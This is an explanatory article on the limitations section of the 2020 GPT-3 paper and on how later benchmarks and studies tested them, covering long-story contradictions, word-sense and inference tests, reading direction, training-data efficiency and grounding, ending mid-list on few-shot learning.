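# The limitations section of the GPT-3 paper and how it held up

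## What did the GPT-3 paper say the model could not do?

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020. It is a language model, a neural network that predicts text. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) described how they trained it and how it scored on more than two dozen datasets. In Section 5, which is a little over a page long, they listed what they thought was wrong with the model. The list is frank, and most of it is specific enough for later researchers to check.

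The model's main novelty was its size. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, also called weights), compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor, GPT-2. The design is otherwise nearly the same. It was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some from books and Wikipedia. A token is the unit of text a language model reads and predicts, and in GPT-3 it averages about 0.7 of an English word. This first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, is called pre-training.

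GPT-3 was pre-trained only to predict the next token from the tokens before it. It writes by predicting a token, adding it to the text and predicting again. It can take in at most 2,048 tokens at a time, or about 1,400 words, and any earlier text has no effect on the next prediction.

### A prompt in place of more training

In 2020 the usual way to get a language model to do a task was fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of that task and so changing its weights. This typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of labeled examples. Brown and colleagues objected that someone has to collect a new set of examples for every new task, and that a large model trained on a narrow set can learn accidental patterns in it, so that its test score overstates how well it does the task. They also pointed out that people can usually learn a new task from a sentence of instruction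 or a couple of examples.

So they left the weights alone and put the task in the prompt. One of their tests was a word puzzle in which the end of a word has moved to the front. A short prompt for it looks like this (the last line is the paper's example, the first two are made up to match):

```
dengar = garden
ndowwi = window
lyinevitab =
```

If the model has picked up the pattern, the most likely next text is "inevitably". GPT-3 solved about 4% of these puzzles with no solved examples in the prompt (zero-shot), 22% with one (one-shot) and 38% with a hundred (few-shot). Improvement that comes from examples or instructions in the prompt is called in-context learning. The network itself doesn't change, so the improvement disappears when the examples are removed.

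Few-shot GPT-3 did very well on many tasks. It answered 71.2% of the questions in TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, more than any fine-tuned model that also had to answer without looking anything up. It also got every two-digit addition problem right. The weaknesses described in Section 5 are odd partly because the model did so well on tasks like these.

GPT-3 is a left-to-right model, which means it predicts each token only from the tokens before it. When such a model processes "bank" in the sentence "The bank was steep and muddy", it has not yet reached the words that rule out a financial institution, and it can use them only at later positions. A bidirectional model, such as Google's BERT, is trained to fill in hidden tokens from the text on both sides, so it can use "steep" and "muddy" directly when it processes "bank". Left-to-right models are the natural choice for writing text, but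 it was reasonable in 2020 to think that bidirectional models had an advantage in judging text that is already complete.

### Tom Brown's part in the paper

The paper has 31 authors, who share credit for its list of limitations. Tom Brown is listed first, but a note marks the first four (Brown, Benjamin Mann, Nick Ryder and Melanie Subbiah) as equal contributors. According to the statement of contributions, Brown and six others built the large models and the software that trained them. Brown also ran pre-training experiments with three colleagues and helped set up the test tasks. He was one of ten people who wrote the text, but the statement does not specify who drafted Section 5, the limitations section. It credits Dario Amodei with having "designed and led the research".

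Brown had joined OpenAI as one of its first 20 employees, according to IANS's *Friends' AI warning changed Anthropic CEO's career* (2026), and co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021. (Despite the headline, Brown is Anthropic's chief compute officer, according to Brown's profile on X.) Work from 2019 on scaling laws persuaded Brown that AI would keep advancing fast. These laws describe how a model's predictions improve regularly with more parameters, data and computing. GPT-3 was a very expensive test of them, so the people who ran it had good reason to look closely at where size had not helped.

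### The list, in the paper's order

Section 5 begins with GPT-3's weaknesses in generating text. Brown and colleagues rated the text's overall quality as high, but found that it sometimes repeated itself over the length of a document, lost coherence in long enough passages, contradicted itself, and included sentences or paragraphs that did not follow from what came before. They did not report how often these faults occurred, but promised to release 500 unselected samples so that readers could judge for themselves.

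The paper's measured results were more favorable to the model. The researchers showed about 80 people in the United States a mix of real news articles and GPT-3's, around 200 words each, and the readers told them apart 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. A second experiment with articles of about 500 words also came out at 52%. These results don't contradict the complaint about long passages, since 500 words is not long. They also don't show that the short articles were free of faults, because the paper notes that repetition and non sequiturs were often too subtle for readers to notice.

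The paper also says GPT-3 struggled with "common sense physics", a weakness "noticed informally" on questions like "If I put cheese into the fridge, will it melt?" Again it gives no count, and its closest measurement suggests the opposite. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, few-shot GPT-3 scored 82.8%, above the previous record of 79.4% by a fine-tuned model. However, some of PIQA's source material was in the training text, and the score fell by about three points when the 29% of items flagged by a check for this were removed. The paper doesn't try to reconcile GPT-3's apparent difficulty with everyday physics and its performance near the record on PIQA.

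The third complaint is that GPT-3 did little better than chance on some tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text. On WiC (Word-in-Context), a yes-or-no test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, and rewording the prompt did not fix this. ANLI (Adversarial Natural Language Inference) asks whether one text implies, contradicts or leaves open another, using items that earlier models got wrong. GPT-3 scored 40% at best, compared with about 33% for guessing. The paper also includes some reading comprehension tests in this complaint, which seems too harsh. On the high-school part of RACE, a set of English exam questions with four options each, GPT-3 scored 46.8%, far below the best fine-tuned model's 90% but well above the 25% expected from guessing.

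The section then turns to possible causes. All the experiments used left-to-right models, because it is easy to generate text with them and to compute the probability they assign to a given answer, which is how the paper scored multiple-choice tests. The experiments included no bidirectional models and no denoising, which trains a model to restore deliberately damaged text. The paper suggests that this might explain the poor results on WiC, ANLI and the reading tests, and conjectures that a bidirectional model of GPT-3's size would be better than GPT-3 at fine-tuning.

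The paper also described a "more fundamental" limitation of scaled-up language models of either kind. The training objective gives every token the same weight, however trivial. It also treats every task as prediction, when a useful assistant might be better thought of as acting towards a goal. And a model trained only on text lacks much context about the physical world. Scaling up pure prediction was therefore "likely to hit limits", and the paper suggested learning the objective from people, fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adding images. In a press statement also titled *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, OpenAI said more bluntly that "we are probably approaching the limits of scaling". The paper's claim was narrower, about the limits of one training objective, and its own curves showed little sign of a nearby limit. Prediction kept improving as computing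 increased a hundredfold, with at most a slight departure from the trend.

The paper next lists poor sample efficiency, meaning that the model learns relatively little from a given amount of training text. GPT-3 was pre-trained on far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

The authors hesitated to call the next item a limitation. They did not know whether few-shot prompting teaches GPT-3 a new task on the spot or only helps it identify one it learned in pre-training. They suspected that the answer varied by task, since word puzzles were probably new to the model and translation certainly was not.

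Models of this size are also expensive and inconvenient to run, and the paper proposed addressing this with distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a large one. The paper finally lists three faults that GPT-3 shares with most deep learning systems: its decisions are hard to interpret, its confidence does not reliably match its accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, and it keeps the biases of its training data.

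### Measured, noticed, conjectured, open

The limitations in Section 5 are all written in the same tone, but the support for them varies widely, and checking them takes different kinds of work.

| Point in Section 5 | What it rested on in 2020 | What would test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Near-chance scores on WiC and ANLI, low scores on some reading tests | Measurement | Later models on the same tests |
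| Incoherence in long texts; cheese in the fridge | Informal impressions | A way of counting the errors, then the count |
| One-way reading as the cause of the weak comparisons; a large bidirectional model better at fine-tuning | Conjecture from earlier research | Both kinds of model, matched in size and training |
| Limits to scaling pure prediction | Forecast from general arguments | Whether models keep gaining from scale alone |
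| Far more training text than a person meets | Rough comparison of quantities | Better estimates of human exposure, and training runs on less text |
| Few-shot prompting as learning or as recognition | Nothing either way; an open question | Tasks that the model cannot have met in pre-training |

The measured limitations are the easiest to check if the question is only whether later models can do the task. If a later model scores 80% on WiC, then language models can do WiC. But that score doesn't show why GPT-3 couldn't, because the later model will probably differ from it in size, training text and fine-tuning all at once. The paper's explanation for the failure therefore needs a separate test.

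Informal impressions have a different problem because they provide no baseline. The paper never reported how many cheese questions GPT-3 got wrong, so nobody can work out how much better a new model is at them. To measure the improvement, someone would first have to write a set of questions, and the result would depend a good deal on which ones they wrote.

In 2020 there was no bidirectional model of GPT-3's size with which to test the conjecture about fine-tuning, and the authors had left fine-tuning GPT-3 itself to future work. The forecast about scaling is the hardest to assess, because it has no date or threshold. In addition, developers might well adopt the remedies proposed alongside it before pure prediction had visibly stopped yielding improvements, and then the forecast would never be cleanly tested. An open question can't turn out false, so one can only ask whether it was a good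 question and whether anybody has answered it.

Brown commented publicly on the model's weaknesses at least twice in the months after the paper. On July 18, 2020, amid excited posts about GPT-3, Brown wrote on X that the model was "surprisingly capable" but "still has many weaknesses", which the authors had tried their best to point out in the paper. In August, in *First Public Talk on GPT-3 by Tom Brown*, Brown (2020) sorted the limitations by how hard they would be to fix. Three would take work but "definitely seem solvable": the cost, an architecture that looked outdated next to Google's T5 (a model that reads its input in both directions), and the guessing-level scores on inference tests such as ANLI. The paper had suggested one-way reading as a possible cause of those scores, but Brown said, "I don't know why that is". A second slide covered faults common to deep learning. Brown said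 that interpretability, unreliable confidence and bias "probably won't be solved by GPT-4".

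## Are long texts and sentence comparisons still a problem, and was one-way reading to blame?

One cause of GPT-3's trouble with long texts is that the model can take in only about 1,400 words at a time. Once a story outgrows that window, GPT-3 keeps writing without access to the opening. A character's name can change because the old one no longer appears in the input.

The news-article test in the GPT-3 paper could not have detected this, because even its 500-word articles fit well inside the context window. Readers did barely better than guessing on GPT-3's articles, but they were paying attention. Brown and colleagues found that they spotted articles from a deliberately bad model 86% of the time at 200 words and 88% at 500. So GPT-3's short articles were hard to tell from human ones, and the weakness that Section 5 describes must lie mostly in longer text, which Brown and colleagues did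 not measure.

### Contradictions in long stories

Newer models can take in hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a short input limit no longer explains why they contradict themselves in long stories. A model can have a story's opening in its input and still contradict it. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConStory-Bench, a test that counts how often this happens, using 2,000 prompts that each ask for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words.

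An AI judge, OpenAI's o4-mini, then searches each story for passages that might conflict, compares them in pairs, and has to quote both sides of any contradiction it reports. In one story, a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone. In another, a patient is named Michael Johnson in a hospital file and Robert Wilson on an identity card.

Longer stories have more room for mistakes, so the main measure is the number of contradictions per 10,000 words. This rate is calculated for each story, and a model's score is the average over all its stories.

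| Model | Average story length (words) | Errors per 10,000 words | Errors per story |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (with reasoning) | 9,050 | 0.113 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,584 | 0.305 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8,929 | 0.520 | 0.37 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 1,442 | 3.447 | 0.38 |

GPT-5's score equals about one detected contradiction per 90,000 words, the length of a novel. MiniMax-M1, an open model from China, had the highest rate of contradictions among the general-purpose models and also wrote far less than it was asked to.

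These figures depend on the judge's accuracy. To check it, Li and colleagues planted 1,000 errors in 200 stories. The judge found 550 of them, and 88% of the errors it reported were planted ones. Two professional web novelists checking the same stories found far fewer, between 14% and 17% (the paper gives both numbers). If the judge misses natural errors as often as planted ones, the true rates are roughly one and a half times those in the table, and GPT-5's would be about 0.18, which is still low. OpenAI made both the judge and the top-ranked model, which is a reason for a little caution about GPT-5's lead.

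The number of contradictions rises roughly in proportion to a story's length, so the ninth thousand words add about as many as the second. This is a milder fault than the one described in Section 5, which said that GPT-3 lost coherence once a passage got long enough. But when a story gets a date or a season wrong, the conflicting passages are on average 30% of the story apart, or about 2,700 words in a story of 9,000. At that distance, GPT-3 would no longer have had the first passage in its context window.

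The ranking in *Lost in Stories* covers models from 2025 and earlier. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer ones on 20 of the same prompts and required at least 12,000 words per story. Writing the story straight through, GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model from March 2026, averaged 0.079 contradictions per 10,000 words. GPT-5 averaged 0.204, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Plus 0.330 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 0.660. Twenty stories of this length come to about 250,000 words, so the four scores represent roughly 2, 5, 8 and 16 contradictions in total, and a different choice of prompts could easily reorder the top models. The rates also didn't rise steadily with length. DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 1.07 contradictions per 10,000 words when the minimum was 3,000 words, compared with 0.660 when it was 12,000.

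The ConWriter program has the model write one scene at a time, keeps a record of what the story has established, and checks each scene against that record before accepting it. This cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's contradiction rate at 12,000 words from 0.660 to 0.326. Much of the remaining problem therefore seems to be keeping track of earlier details, which ordinary software can help with. Both studies count only contradictions, so they don't measure GPT-3's other faults in long texts, repetition and non sequiturs.

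### Does "club" mean the same thing twice?

GPT-3's measured weaknesses were in comparing sentences. In a WiC item, for example, the model has to decide whether a word such as "club" has the same meaning in two sentences, such as "She joined the tennis club" and "The club voted to raise its fees" (both made up here).

*WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) discusses an item much like this one. The human label was "same", because a club is an organized group of people in both sentences. A language model answered "different", because one sentence was about a sporting or social club and the other about a body that makes decisions. Some dictionaries would also separate these two senses. The item doesn't specify how fine a distinction to draw, so the person or model answering has to guess.

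That doesn't account for GPT-3's 49.4%. On the same test set, a fine-tuned BERT scored 69.6% and the best fine-tuned model 76.1%, so the labels were consistent enough to learn. Those models did have thousands of labeled examples from which to learn where one meaning ends and another begins, while GPT-3 had 32. But even 32 examples should have helped, and GPT-3 did no better than guessing.

In the paper's full table of results, GPT-3 scored 0% on WiC at every size when the prompt contained no examples. Random guessing would get half of the answers right, so a score of zero can't come from failing to understand the words. It must come from how the researchers phrased the question or scored the answer. The format may also have lowered GPT-3's scores when the prompt did include examples.

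Zhou and colleagues tested how much it matters that WiC doesn't specify where one meaning of a word ends and another begins. They gave models a list of the word's possible senses along with the two sentences. They used six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from the Llama 3, Mistral and DeepSeek families, which are well behind the current state of the art. They also built new items in the style of WiC, because the models might have seen the originals in training.

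| Average accuracy of the six models | Without a list of senses | With a list of senses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Broad senses, answer only | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Broad senses, explanation first | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Fine senses, answer only | 67.7% | 71.9% |
| Fine senses, explanation first | 66.8% | 71.4% |

The list of senses helped in all four settings. The test isn't perfect, because the list also gives the model information about the word, but the models' mistakes support the same conclusion. On the broad items, with no list and no explanation, the models were right on 94% of the pairs labeled "different" and only 56% of those labeled "same", so they were drawing distinctions that the labels didn't.

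The researchers then had people look at a sample of the models' mistakes. On the fine-grained items, the annotators judged that the model had been right in 76 of 140 supposed errors and had misunderstood the word in only 19. On the broad items they sided with the model less often, in 39 of 120. Most items had a single annotator, who read the model's explanation before judging it, and a fluent explanation may have swayed some of them. Even allowing generously for that, some of the points models lose on WiC come from problems with the test, so a score in the 70s or 80s doesn't measure the share of words a model understands.

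### ANLI, and the score that Section 5 played down

The GPT-3 paper is not quite consistent about ANLI, a test with three rounds of increasing difficulty. Few-shot GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on them, where guessing gives about 33%. The results section reports "signs of life" in the third round, because GPT-3 closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best fine-tuned model, which scored only 48.3%. The limitations section, however, describes GPT-3 as doing little better than chance on the test. That is fair for the first two rounds but somewhat harsh for the third, where GPT-3's seven-point lead over guessing was too large to be luck, given the standard deviation of 1.2 points that the paper reports.

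By 2024, left-to-right models had improved a lot at comparing sentences but had not mastered it. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six base models, which have only been pre-trained, on the third round of Adversarial NLI (ANLI). The largest was Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters. The models did poorly with no examples in the prompt and much better with one, but none scored above 70%, even with ten or more.

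This result is now old and leaves out everything that later training adds, such as learning from human feedback and learning to reason before answering, so it is weak evidence of what models can do in late 2026. Newer scores are scarce, partly because developers had largely stopped reporting inference tests when they released a model, as Madaan and colleagues noted. Researchers still use the third round, though. *The ROI of Small Examples* (2026), for instance, uses it to compare prompts whose examples differ in length.

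Ambiguous labels are a problem for inference tests too. Madaan and colleagues checked 40 wrong answers that the largest Llama gave on MNLI, an older and easier entailment test, and found that every one was open to interpretation.

### Was one-way reading the cause?

Section 5 suggested that one-way reading might explain these poor comparisons. GPT-3's processing of the first sentence can't take into account which detail in the second will matter. But by the time it answers, it can draw on both sentences. One-way reading makes comparison harder, and the question is whether it does so enough to keep a model at the level of guessing.

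It isn't. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, pointed to PaLM, a left-to-right model from Google. PaLM was stuck near chance on WiC at 62 billion parameters and rose above it at 540 billion, and it read in the same direction throughout. All six models in the WiC study of 2026 are left-to-right as well. The smallest have 7 or 8 billion parameters, a twentieth of GPT-3's number, and without a list of senses they scored between 56% and 70% on the fine-grained items. On ANLI, the larger Llama and Mistral models came out far ahead of a fine-tuned BERT, which reads in both directions. (That comparison flatters them a little, since the people who wrote ANLI's items were trying to fool models of BERT's kind.)

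Too little training may be a better explanation. Madaan and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter model from scratch and tested it during training. Its ANLI score began to improve only after about 250 billion tokens and passed the fine-tuned BERT after about 500 billion. GPT-3's training ended at 300 billion. The two models differ in size and training text, so the numbers don't apply exactly to GPT-3, but OpenAI quite possibly stopped training it at about the point where this ability starts to appear.

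The opposite test is to see whether a bidirectional model can do what GPT-3 couldn't. Samuel (2024), in *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, found a way to prompt DeBERTa, a bidirectional Microsoft model with 1.5 billion parameters, as if it were GPT-3. With one example in the prompt, it scored 50.3% on WiC, no better than guessing, so reading in both directions was not enough for it to do the task.

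On RTE, a simpler entailment test with two possible answers, DeBERTa did much better. It scored 64.1% with one example, against 49.5% for a version of GPT-3 of about the same size. The full GPT-3, with more than a hundred times as many parameters, scored 70.4% in the same setting. DeBERTa and GPT-3 also learned from different text, so reading direction may not account for the whole gap. Still, this is the best evidence for the paper's explanation, and it suggests the explanation was half right. At a given size, two-way reading seems to help a model judge whether one sentence implies another, but it doesn't explain the more striking failure on WiC.

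### The conjecture about fine-tuning

The paper also conjectured that a large bidirectional model would beat GPT-3 at fine-tuning. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci and colleagues, 2025) allows a fair comparison of bidirectional and one-way models. Its Ettin models come in pairs, one of each kind, with the same size (up to 1 billion parameters) and the same training text.

After fine-tuning on MNLI, a bidirectional Ettin model with 400 million parameters scored 91.3%, slightly above the 89.9% scored by a left-to-right one with 1 billion. The left-to-right models were better at generating text. Converting one kind into the other by further training didn't produce a model as good as one trained that way from the start. For example, a left-to-right model later trained to fill in hidden tokens still did worse than a model that had always trained on that task.

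This supports the conjecture only up to 1 billion parameters. GPT-3 is 175 times larger, and an advantage of one or two points could easily vanish at that scale. The conjecture also matters much less in practice now, because GPT-3 did much to end the practice of fine-tuning a separate model for each task.

### Ways around reading in one direction

Section 5 also expected left-to-right models to be weak at filling in blanks, where the right answer depends on what comes after the gap. OpenAI found a cheap fix. Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*, cut training documents into three pieces and moved the middle piece to the end. Take the sentence "The bank was steep and muddy":

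```
original order:    The bank | was steep | and muddy
training order:    The bank | and muddy | was steep
```

Markers between the pieces indicate what has moved. The model still predicts each token from the ones before it, but now the text on both sides of the gap comes before the missing part. The researchers could rearrange a large share of the training documents this way without making the model worse at ordinary writing. The method is useful for programming assistants, which often have to insert code in the middle of a file.

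An even simpler method, which needs no training, is to include the whole prompt twice, as Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) of Google did in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*. When the model processes the second copy, it already has all of the first, so it can interpret each word using the words that come after it in the prompt. For a WiC item, the model processes the first sentence again after it has processed the second.

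They tried this on models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, with the models answering directly. Repetition clearly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and clearly worsened them in none. In multiple-choice tests it helped more when the answer options came before the question, as one would expect if reading order is the problem. So one-way reading does hurt performance, even in models far stronger than GPT-3. However, the tests were mostly of knowledge and mathematics, and didn't include WiC or ANLI.

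Most of the benefit disappeared when the researchers asked the models to reason step by step before answering. A model that reasons in writing often starts by restating the question, which creates the second copy.

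## Do language models still need far more text than a person?

Brown and colleagues noted in Section 5 that GPT-3 was pre-trained on much more text than a person sees in a lifetime, but they did not calculate how much more. BabyLM, a yearly competition that began in 2023, offers a basis for comparison because its entrants train language models on about as many words as a child hears.

The organizers set that amount at 100 million words. In *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) start from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. By age 12 that adds up to 24 to 84 million words, which they rounded up.

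GPT-3's 300 billion tokens are about 210 billion words, or 2,100 times the BabyLM figure. Without the rounding, the ratio would be between 2,500 and 8,750. GPT-3 was trained on some of its text more than once (Wikipedia 3.4 times), but without the repeats, the total is still about 240 billion tokens. Someone who heard 7 million words a year for 80 years would hear only 560 million. GPT-3's total is 375 times that, and what a person reads wouldn't come close to making up the difference.

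### Later models train on even more

| Model | Training text | Tokens per parameter | Compared with 100 million words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3 (2020), 175 billion parameters | 300 billion tokens | 1.7 | 2,100 times |
| Llama 2 (2023), 70 billion parameters | 2 trillion tokens | 29 | about 14,000 times |
| Largest Ettin models (2025), 1 billion parameters | up to 2 trillion tokens | up to 2,000 | up to about 14,000 times |

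The turning point was a 2022 DeepMind study, usually called Chinchilla after its model. It examined how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text, and recommended about 20 tokens per parameter. By that standard, GPT-3 was far too large for its training text. Developers have since gone well past 20, because a small model trained for a long time is cheaper to run than a large one. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts current practice at up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. Training on trillions of words was still typical in 2026, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

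These totals partly reflect price. Text was cheap and computing was expensive, so developers used more of the first to save on the second.

Computing efficiency has improved enormously. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reported training a model slightly better than GPT-2 in about three hours for $73, in a post quoted by Willison (2026). OpenAI's original 2019 run took a week and cost about $43,000. Some of the saving comes from better chips, and the lower cost doesn't show that the new model learned from less text.

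### What a model can learn from 100 million words

Researchers have to limit a model's training text to find out how much it needs. The main track of the BabyLM competition allows 100 million words, and a smaller track allows 10 million. ELC-BERT, which won the first round, scored 0.74 on a weighted average of several tests, while Llama 2, which was trained on 2 trillion tokens, scored 0.71.

That result is less impressive than it looks. ELC-BERT owed its lead to one test, which checks whether a model relies on grammatical patterns rather than superficial ones when its training examples fit both. Without that test, Llama 2 would have scored slightly higher. Entrants fine-tuned their models on the language-understanding tasks, while the organizers only prompted Llama 2. The organizers also dropped test items with words that were very rare in the 10-million-word training set, which helped the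 small models.

Llama 2 scored higher than ELC-BERT on the understanding tasks (0.84 against 0.78), even without the task-specific training that ELC-BERT had. On English grammar, ELC-BERT matched Llama 2 after training on only 100 million words. ELC-BERT scored 0.85 and Llama 2 scored 0.84 on BLiMP, which tests whether a model finds a sentence like "The dogs bark" more probable than "The dogs barks".

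The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, combined left-to-right training with filling in blanks. A fill-in model normally predicts a hidden token at that token's own position. GPT-BERT predicts it one position earlier, where a left-to-right model would, so one network can train on both tasks. A mix of about seven parts filling in to one part left-to-right worked well. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (Hu, Mueller and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-BERT scored 86.1% on BLiMP, within 2.5 points of people, while the best baseline scored 69.2%. But it scored only 58.4% on EWoK, a test of everyday knowledge where guessing scores 50%, and most other entries were close to guessing.

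Hu and colleagues also found that entries using more computing power scored higher, and the top ones tended to train on the same text many times. Children don't hear every sentence hundreds of times, so since 2025 the rules have limited training to about ten passes over the text. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that no main-track entry that year beat the GPT-BERT baseline on language tasks. They also found that 100 million words were too few for models to learn reliably from examples in a prompt, the ability GPT-3 was built to show.

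GPT-BERT was still a baseline in 2026, and everyday knowledge was still the weak point. When *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) appeared, the highest EWoK score in the 100-million-word track was 59.5%. In the 10-million-word track, an autonomous AI research system called Qiushi Engine produced the top-scoring model overall as of September 8, 2026. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, compared that model with nine other leading entries. The ten models scored between 36% and 41% on questions about everyday physical actions and uses, where guessing averages 37.5%. GPT-3's trouble with cheese in the fridge was only an informal impression, but models trained on this little text clearly have the same kind of trouble.

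### Using computing in place of text

Other researchers study how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing, rather than comparing models with children. Their motive is practical. Kim and colleagues cite estimates that each year the supply of web text grows by about 3%, while the computing used for pre-training grows fourfold.

They limited themselves to 200 million tokens and trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Training on the same text repeatedly helped at first, but after too many passes the models overfitted, meaning they fitted the training text more closely but got worse at predicting new text. Making the model larger eventually hurt too.

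Much stronger weight decay fixed this. Weight decay keeps pulling a model's weights towards zero during training, which discourages the model from memorizing. The common setting of 0.1 comes from the GPT-3 paper, and Kim and colleagues found that their larger models needed about 30 times as much. Their best single model matched what the usual method would achieve with 2.09 times the text. An ensemble, which averaged the predictions of five such models, raised this to 3.75 times. Their headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

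A single 300-million-parameter model, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models, retained 83% of the ensemble's improvement, so the ensemble doesn't have to be kept. Kim and colleagues saw similar savings at up to 1.6 billion tokens, still less than a hundredth of GPT-3's training text.

They also tried the approach on the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, which had already gone through ordinary pre-training. An ensemble of eight copies, further trained on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests. A single copy trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Part of the ensemble's lead came from better training settings, which the single copy did not get.

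Q Labs reported a larger reduction in training text in March 2026, according to *NanoGPT Slowrun* (skybrian, 2026). Its ensemble, with 18 billion parameters in total, learned as much from 100 million tokens as a standard model does from 1 billion. Even if a tenfold reduction carried over to GPT-3, the model would still need 21 billion words, or 210 times BabyLM's limit.

There are also signs that these methods have diminishing returns:

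- Ensembles: the remaining gain shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of models, according to *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026). Two models capture about half of the possible benefit and five about four-fifths.
- Repetition: about four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, but larger models can't go much further. With the amount of text fixed, *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) found that the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.
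- Weight decay: a strong setting makes a model worse when it reads its text only once. It pays off when text is scarce and computing plentiful, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found with 250 million tokens.

Nobody has shown that the savings hold for a leading model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) tested models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 3 billion tokens. It describes its projection for 70 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens as illustrative.

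### Diffusion models and repeated text

Diffusion language models may be better suited to repetition. They learn by recovering hidden tokens in any order, and training hides different ones on each pass:

```
first pass:     The ____ was steep and ____
second pass:    ____ bank was ____ and muddy
```

A diffusion model gets a new exercise each time it trains on the same sentence. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025), left-to-right models did better at first but began to overfit as the training text was repeated, and diffusion models overtook them with enough computing.

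Diffusion models' advantage may have little to do with the order in which they predict tokens. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes it mainly to randomly hiding tokens. Left-to-right models did as well or better with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. At BabyLM's scale, a diffusion model won the 2025 main-track award for language tasks with a score of 58.4, but the best GPT-BERT baseline scored 63.0. Ten passes over the data may be too few for diffusion's advantage to appear.

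### Would it help to see the world?

The GPT-3 paper suggested that pre-training could be made more efficient through better algorithms or through grounding in the physical world, meaning experience that connects words to things. Better algorithms have produced measurable gains. Grounding has so far done poorly in BabyLM, which offered a track for models trained on 100 million words plus images.

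Three teams entered BabyLM's image-and-text track in 2024 and one entered in 2025, but none beat the organizers' baselines. The baselines show no clear benefit from images. On the 2025 language tasks, the two image-and-text baselines scored 55.8 and 54.7, while a GPT-2 trained on text alone scored 55.4. One team in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* beat earlier image-and-text baselines, but confirmed that such models tend to do worse on purely linguistic tests. The organizers merged the track into the text tracks for 2026 because it had too few entries and weak results, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026).

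This is a weak test of the paper's idea. Looking at captioned photographs is very different from handling objects and watching what happens to them. Captions also replaced speech and stories as half the words in the suggested training set, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the image data they supplied may have limited the models' performance. Sight can't be essential for learning language, since blind children learn it largely without difficulty, but Hu and colleagues cite research linking sight to faster learning.

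### Is a child a fair comparison?

One objection is that a child doesn't start from scratch, because evolution shaped the brain that does the learning. Warstadt and colleagues list innate biases among the possible reasons why children need so little language, along with senses such as sight and touch, and interaction with other people. GPT-3 also learned a great deal that no child knows, including the answers to most of a general-knowledge quiz, so the ratio of 2,100 compares learners who ended up knowing different things.

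The first part of this objection helps explain the gap but doesn't remove it, and Section 5 claimed only that the gap exists. The point about wider knowledge is stronger, and BabyLM's results partly support it. If a model can come close to people on a grammar test after training on 100 million words, then most of GPT-3's text was not needed for grammar. But models trained on a child's share of words score little better than guessing on tests of everyday knowledge, and the cause can't be that obscure facts took up their training text. Much of what a child knows about kitchens comes from being in one, and the transcripts, subtitles and stories in BabyLM's training set may never state it.

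### Did pure prediction reach a limit?

Section 5 also warned that scaling up pure text prediction was likely to hit limits, and developers have since adopted all three remedies it proposed: learning the objective from people, reinforcement learning, and adding images. In 2022 OpenAI combined the first two to make InstructGPT, fine-tuning GPT-3 on people's sample answers and rankings, and it used a similar method for ChatGPT. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have also relied heavily on reinforcement learning to train models to reason, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check. The leading models now take images as well as text.

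Developers add these methods to models that have already learned to predict text. They had good reason to do so even while pre-training was still improving, because a model that is good at continuing a document won't necessarily answer a question. Wide adoption of the methods therefore doesn't prove that prediction alone had reached a limit. Kim and colleagues expect the supply of text to be a limit, but they still train their models only to predict the next token, using stronger weight decay and ensembles.

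## Does few-shot prompting teach a new task or call up a known one?

Brown and colleagues weren't sure whether solved examples teach GPT-3 a new task or only help it identify one it already knows. In Section 5 they described the possibilities as a spectrum, with four points on it:

- The examples in the prompt look just like examples in the training text.
- The task is familiar, but its format is new.
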